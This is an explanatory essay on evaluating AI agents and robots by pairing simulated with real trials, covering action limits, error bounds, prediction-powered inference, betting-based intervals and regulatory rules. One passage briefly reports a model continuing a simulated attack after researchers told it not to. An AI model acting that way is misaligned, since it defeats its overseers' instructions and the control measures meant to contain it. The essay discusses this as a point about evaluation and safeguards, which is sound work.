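Developers can give similar guarantees for some of what a language agent does. Suppose a refund agent can pay customers only through a small conventional program, which sends money only to the card used for the order and never sends more than the customer paid. Then no customer can get back more than the price of the order, however persuasive or dishonest they are. The shop can establish this without simulated customers by checking that the program works, that the order records are correct and that the agent has no other way to move money.

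Disconnecting an agent from the internet would prevent it from attacking anyone online, whatever it believed about them. But the developer has to make sure the connection is off, which it wasn't in the incidents Anthropic reported. An instruction to the model is less reliable than disconnection, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued its simulated attack even when researchers had told it not to.

As with following distance, a stricter limit gives a stronger guarantee but worse service. If the program pays at most $100 per refund and makes at most 500 refunds a day, the shop can't lose more than $50,000 a day, even if every request is fraudulent. But if 800 honest customers return something on the day after a sale, 300 of them will have to wait. The shop could set a lower limit for the first weeks after launch and raise it as it gathers evidence from real customers.

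Limits on actions don't help when the harm comes from what the agent says. Suppose it wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for returns has passed, and she gives up. The agent hasn't moved any money or changed the database, so it has broken no limit on its actions, but the shop has cheated her. A program could look up the deadline and insert it into the message, but it could not check every sentence the agent might write for every way of misleading someone.

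The shop could let the agent send only approved sentences, which would guarantee what customers read but remove most of the reason for using a language model. It could instead have a second language model check each message before it is sent. How often that model misses a misleading answer depends on what customers ask and how the agent replies, so the shop would have to measure the miss rate in conversations with real or simulated customers.

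Limits also cannot make an agent useful. An agent that refuses every refund would never exceed the payment limit. To find out how often an agent pays customers who are owed money, the shop has to test whether the agent understands their requests and asks for any details they leave out.

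## What can a simulator and a few real trials guarantee together?

A developer can combine real and simulated trials by running some cases both ways and using the difference in results to correct the simulated average. The corrected average can be trustworthy even if the simulator is poor. A guarantee that relies on the simulator's accuracy alone would need far more accuracy than anyone can check.

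### How accurate would the model have to be?

Total variation distance is a common measure of how much a counterpart model differs from real people. It is the largest difference between the probability of any event with the model and its probability with real people. In the earlier merge example, where 80% of real drivers and 95% of simulated ones yield, the distance is 0.15.

Let ε be the largest such distance in any situation the agent reaches, and suppose that an interaction has H steps and a score between 0 and 1. In the formula given earlier for the sim-to-real gap, the final scores that multiply the errors are never below 0 or above 1. A single step can therefore contribute at most ε, so

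|J(π, ĥ) − J(π, h)| ≤ Hε

Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second is 100 steps. If ε is 0.001, the simulated score could be off by 0.1. A planner that never crashes in simulation might therefore crash in one of every ten such drives, so the bound is useless for rare accidents.

An error this large can happen. Suppose a real driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something that makes the planner crash, and simulated drivers never do it. Over 100 steps, the crash rate is zero in simulation and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, on the road.

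To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need an ε of 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million steps without a surprise just to show that fewer than 1 in 100 million steps include a real driver doing something the model rules out. At ten steps a second, this is almost a year of continuous driving.

Conversations have fewer steps but much larger errors. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the share of very short messages differed by 28 percentage points between people and GPT-4o. If the difference were that large at every turn, ε would be at least 0.28, and after four turns the bound would exceed 1 and so rule nothing out. Yet GPT-4o's calibration error was only about 10 points. The bound is so loose because it counts every error in full, whether or not the error affects the result.

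### Accuracy on old records is not enough

Developers usually check a counterpart model against records of an earlier agent. Suppose an old planner cut in at 1 merge in 1,000 and waited at the rest. A traffic model might have an error of 0 when the test car waits and the maximum error of 1 when it cuts in. Its average error on the old planner's merges would be 0.001, but its error would be 1 on every merge by a new planner that always cuts in.

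More generally, if the new agent reaches each situation at most C times as often as the old one did, the simulator's average error can be up to C times as large for the new agent. Only trials of the new agent with real people can show how they respond in situations the old agent never reached. Those trials also produce real scores for the new agent, which the developer can use to correct the simulated score without estimating ε.

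### Correcting the simulated average

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for making such corrections. Statisticians introduced it in 2023 for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a program labels many more. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to robots. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

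1. Draw n cases at random from the population of interest, and test the agent on each one twice, once in reality and once in simulation.
2. Draw another N cases from the same population, and test the agent on them only in simulation.
3. Average the simulated scores from the second step.
4. Add the average difference between the real and simulated scores from the first step.

If F is the real score on a case and G the simulated one, then

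estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ Gⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

variance = Var(G)/N + Var(F − G)/n

The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the second average removes any error the simulator adds to the first. The simulator's quality affects only the variance.

Suppose a shop tests a refund agent on 100 tasks with both real and simulated customers, and on another 2,000 with simulated customers only. On the 100 tasks, the agent succeeds 60% of the time with real customers and 70% with simulated ones. It also succeeds on 70% of the 2,000. Subtracting the simulator's 10-point overestimate from that 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. If the agent had succeeded on 72% of the 2,000 tasks, the estimate would be 62%, because the 100 paired tasks would appear slightly harder than average.

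With the real customers alone, the 95% confidence interval is ±9.6 percentage points. The benefit of adding the simulations depends on how often the real and simulated results disagree on the same task. Suppose they disagree on 14 of the 100. To produce a gap of 10 points, the agent must have succeeded only in simulation on 12 tasks and only in reality on 2. Then Var(F − G) is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the interval is

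±1.96 × √(0.13/100 + 0.21/2,000) = ±7.3 points

This is about as precise as a trial with 170 real customers. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so even unlimited simulations would narrow the interval only to ±7.1.

If the results disagree on 26 tasks, the interval is ±10.0 points, and the shop would have done better without the simulator. Even so, the simulator is much better than chance, since one that assigned its successes at random would disagree on about 46 tasks.

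### Giving a weak simulator less weight

The loss occurs because the basic method always gives the simulator full weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that multiplies every simulated score by a weight λ:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ λGⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − λGᵢ)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the resulting variance for a simple average:

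λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

variance = (1/n) × [1 − N/(N + n) × ρ²] × Var(F)

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores on the same cases. The part in square brackets is never more than 1, so the best weight can't make the estimate less precise than the real trials alone. In the refund example, the intervals become:

| Tasks on which real and simulated results disagree | Correlation | Basic method | Tuned method |
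|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 100 | 0.71 | ±7.3 | ±6.9 |
| 26 of 100 | 0.45 | ±10.0 | ±8.6 |
| 46 of 100 | 0 | ±13.3 | ±9.6 |

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weight and the variance from the same few pairs, which can make the interval too narrow. When Badithela and colleagues tested the *Sim2Val* intervals, they saw signs that the intervals missed the true average more often as the number of simulations grew. Their own method, SureSim, uses intervals with guaranteed coverage for any number of trials.

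### Savings in robot tests

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They copied the robot, its cameras and the table into a simulator, and added up to about 2,100 simulated objects from existing collections. Each analysis used 60 paired trials, and they repeated it with 100 random selections of the real data. They worked out how many more real trials they would have needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation.

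| Software controlling the robot | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained only to move a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, a general-purpose robot model, with four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | None |

In the last test, predicting that the hardest position was hard no longer improved the simulator's score, and the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences that remained. The same simulator can therefore be useful for one set of cases and useless for another.

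The savings also depended on how Badithela and colleagues compared simulated and real trials. Because small differences in position can change whether a grasp succeeds, they simulated 20 slightly different placements for each real one and averaged the scores.

The guarantee is weaker in this experiment because the method assumes that all the cases come from the same population, but the real objects were toys and the additional simulated ones came from other collections. If the additional objects are easier to grasp, the simulated average will be too high, and the correction, which is calculated only from the toys, won't remove this error. The researchers say that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

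*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied prediction-powered inference to a more delicate grasping task, with only 20 paired trials at a time. Three sets of 20 real trials gave success rates between 55% and 75% for the model π₀.₅. Using each set to correct the estimate from large-scale simulations reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points. One estimate moved from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% measured in a larger set of real trials. Three sets are too few to measure the spread reliably, but the reduction fits the theory.

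The largest saving comes from a driving study. Luo, Yang and colleagues rebuilt 138 real intersection events in a simulator and added 781 simulated ones. Their estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle was as precise as one from 807 real events, because the real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. But the driving software run in the simulator had also produced the real recordings, so it probably often repeated roughly what it had done on the road. The result is also for an average distance, not a crash rate. In their test of a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulations reduced the estimate's variance by less than 1%.

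### Methods that need no exact pairs

Testers often cannot run the same case both in simulation and in the real world. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to predict the agent's real score from a description of the case. The network can learn from data on simulations, other places or earlier versions of the agent. Its prediction replaces the simulated score G. The correction must still come from real results for the current agent that were left out of the network's training.

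In one experiment, the researchers had 200 results for a new driving policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. *X4Val* reduced the variance by 38.4%, which makes the 200 results as informative as about 325. In a second experiment, which evaluated a policy from the United States on German roads, the reduction was 15–20%. The first experiment used scores from a closed-loop simulation in place of real results, and the second measured how far the policy's proposed paths were from recorded ones, so the policy didn't drive a real car in either.

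Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a different way, to decide how to bet on the next real result. Their method has four steps:

1. For every possible value of the true success rate, open an imaginary account containing $1.
2. Before each real trial, use the simulators to choose a bet against each value. The odds are fair if that value is correct.
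3. After the trial, update the accounts, and give more weight to simulators that predicted the result well.
4. For a 95% interval, discard any value whose account reaches $20.

Suppose the success rate being tested is 90%, and the bet multiplies the account by 0.9 after a success and by 1.9 after a failure. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the account doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever growing from $1 to $20 is at most 5%. But if the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the account reaches about $48, and the developer can rule out 90%.

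Chen and Weng (2026) prove in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* that the interval is valid whether the simulators are good or bad, because bad bets only widen it. The developer can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), an earlier paper on the same idea, gave an estimate without an interval.

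In tests on synthetic data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. With up to 30 trials, they were 32% narrower. The average combines older and newer methods, so it doesn't show the gain over the best alternative. It also excludes SureSim, which could run on only one of the tasks.

Chen and Weng's betting method uses only an average score and a measure of the scores' spread from each simulator. In a test with a humanoid robot, large sets of made-up score distributions did about as well overall as three physics simulations of the robot. The method may therefore suit a developer with only a few real trials and no good simulator. A developer whose simulator predicts which cases are hard should gain more from pairing, since betting doesn't use that information.

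### When the simulated part is a person

A test case for a robot is an object in a position, which an experimenter can copy. When an agent serves a customer, the test case also includes the customer's knowledge, patience and way of writing. The developer has to decide which of these the simulated customer should share with the real one.

The human trials of τ-bench contain suitable pairs, because people and language models played the same customers. But the researchers used the pairs to measure how wrong the simulated customers were, and did not calculate a corrected success rate with a confidence interval. Luo, Watson and colleagues cite work that uses the same statistics to reduce the cost of human feedback on language models. In that work, a program replaces some of the people who judge answers, which is easier than replacing a participant in the conversation.

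Current simulated customers would probably save few human trials. The best score Kantharuban and Mueller found for predicting individual outcomes was 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2. At that correlation, the tuned method would save only about 5% of the human trials.

Even a perfect simulated customer can't fully predict a real result, because two real customers with the same task may get different results. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% on the other half. If a perfect simulator ran each task once, its results would have a correlation of 0.375 with the real ones. With 100 pairs and 2,000 simulations, the tuned interval would be ±8.9 points, compared with ±9.6 without simulation. Running each task many times in the simulator and averaging the results, as SureSim does with placements, would narrow it to ±7.7.

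To do better, a simulator has to predict differences between people as well as between tasks. Kantharuban and Mueller test this on pairs of people who had different outcomes on the same task, by checking how often their simulated versions also have different outcomes. A developer could use this check before paying for a large paired trial.

The sample of people matters as much as the sample of tasks. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate of 50% would have to be raised by 0.6 points for white speakers of Standard American English and lowered by 10.6 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that recruited only one of these groups would get the wrong correction for the other, and a single average for both would hide the difference.

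Each participant in that study also did four tasks. If some people find every task difficult, four conversations with one person give less information than one conversation with each of four people. An interval that treats all the conversations as independent would then be too narrow, so the developer should estimate uncertainty from the variation between people.

### What the interval assumes

The corrected estimate applies only to the population that supplied the cases. If a shop recruits students to play customers, the estimate applies to students playing that role, not to real customers. Luo, Yang and colleagues warn that companies often collect data from interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. A developer can still test difficult cases more often if they reweight the results, as in importance sampling.

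The developer also can't select paired cases for their surprising simulations and then treat them as a random sample. In his survey experiment, Zerhoudi simulated sending human respondents the 20% of comparisons on which six language models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, the share with an error of more than 10 percentage points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement between simulators is therefore a reasonable guide to where human data are most needed, but simulators that agree can still be wrong.

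As with real trials alone, the result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and updating the agent could also change the simulator's error. *X4Val* can use results from older versions, but it still needs new real trials to correct its predictions for the current one.

The customers must not change either, whether with the season or because they have learned how the agent behaves. Chen and Weng's method lets the developer keep checking the interval, but it assumes that the true average stays the same. A developer can repeat a small paired trial each month and start a new estimate if the correction changes.

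When failures are rare, all of these methods still need large real trials. Suppose the agent never fails in 100 paired tests or in 2,000 simulated ones. The variance formula then gives an interval of ±0, which is obviously wrong. By the rule of three, the pairs show only that the real and simulated results disagree in less than about 3% of cases. The real failure rate could therefore be up to about 3 percentage points above the simulated one, however many simulations the developer runs.

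To show this way that crashes occur in fewer than one drive in a million, the developer would need about 3 million paired drives without a disagreement. A simulator can make estimates of common events more precise, but it can't replace the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure the death rate unless the developer also assumes something about the simulator's accuracy.

### When a biased simulator ranks agents correctly

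A developer choosing between two agents needs less than an accurate score for each. If the simulator's bias is its average error for an agent, then

simulated lead of A over B = real lead + (bias for A − bias for B)

If a simulator's bias is the same for two agents, it cancels when they are compared. Suppose agent A really succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 55%. A simulator that adds 10 points to both gives 70% and 65%, so the order and the difference are both correct. If it adds 10 points for A and 17 for B, it gives 70% and 72%, and the developer chooses the worse agent. Unequal biases keep the ranking correct only if they favour the better agent or if their difference is smaller than the real lead.

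Comparing two estimates often cancels only part of their error. When Zerhoudi compared countries instead of estimating each country's answers separately, the average error fell from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points. Disagreement between the models was also a better warning of errors in comparisons than in single estimates. The models disagreed more on a wrong comparison than on a correct one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single estimates. These results come from survey answers, so they don't show how much of a simulated customer's bias would cancel when two agents are compared.

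*RoboWorld* (2026) used a neural network to generate what a robot's cameras would show after each action. It reports that the resulting ranking of eight robot policies closely matched a leaderboard based on real tests, and that the match improved with more trials. This is encouraging, but robots that move objects don't have to deal with a simulated person or agent that might treat one policy more kindly than another.

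Simulated users that favour one agent bias the agents' scores unequally. Agents' scores and ranks shifted when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to excuse a chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback.

They also tested a fault that could hide real differences between agents. If a user was unhappy with the agent in the original session, the software that writes the simulated user's profile may describe that person as permanently hard to please. The simulated user then complains even when a new agent does everything right. This penalises a good agent more than a bad one, which would have received complaints anyway.

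A developer can protect a comparison from both faults by measuring the correction separately for each agent, because tests of A can't show that the simulated users are kinder to B. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies that shares its main title with the study by Xu and colleagues, notes that recent methods for combining real and simulated tests don't address comparisons. But a developer can easily extend the basic method to comparisons by subtracting one agent's corrected estimate from the other's.

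The subtraction makes the result less precise. With 100 separate pairs and 2,000 separate simulations for each agent, and 14 disagreements per 100 pairs, the interval for the difference is about ±10.4 points. That is too wide to confirm a 5-point lead, which would take more than 400 pairs for each agent. If the developer assumes the simulator is equally biased for both agents, simulation alone can settle the ranking with much less work, but the ranking is only as reliable as that assumption.

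### What regulators require

Regulators of automated vehicles accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show it is credible. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools. The manufacturer must describe what the tools can do, show that their software works correctly, compare their results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The assessment also covers the experience of the people who use the tools.

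The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving take the same approach. They list the interaction of road users among the parts of a simulation that may need validation, along with sensors, weather and the vehicle. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems. Under the draft, manufacturers would provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Simulated results can support that argument if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible.

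The EU rules are less specific than a statistical guarantee. They let the manufacturer define how closely simulated and physical results must match for the intended use, and they don't prescribe a method such as prediction-powered inference. A manufacturer could still use paired trials to report how uncertain its corrected result is.

The value of the comparison depends heavily on which physical tests the manufacturer uses. On a test track, the other car is often a soft dummy on a programmed platform or a car driven by a professional following instructions. A close match between the simulator and these tests can validate the simulated brakes and sensors, but it provides little evidence about whether an ordinary driver would let the test car in.
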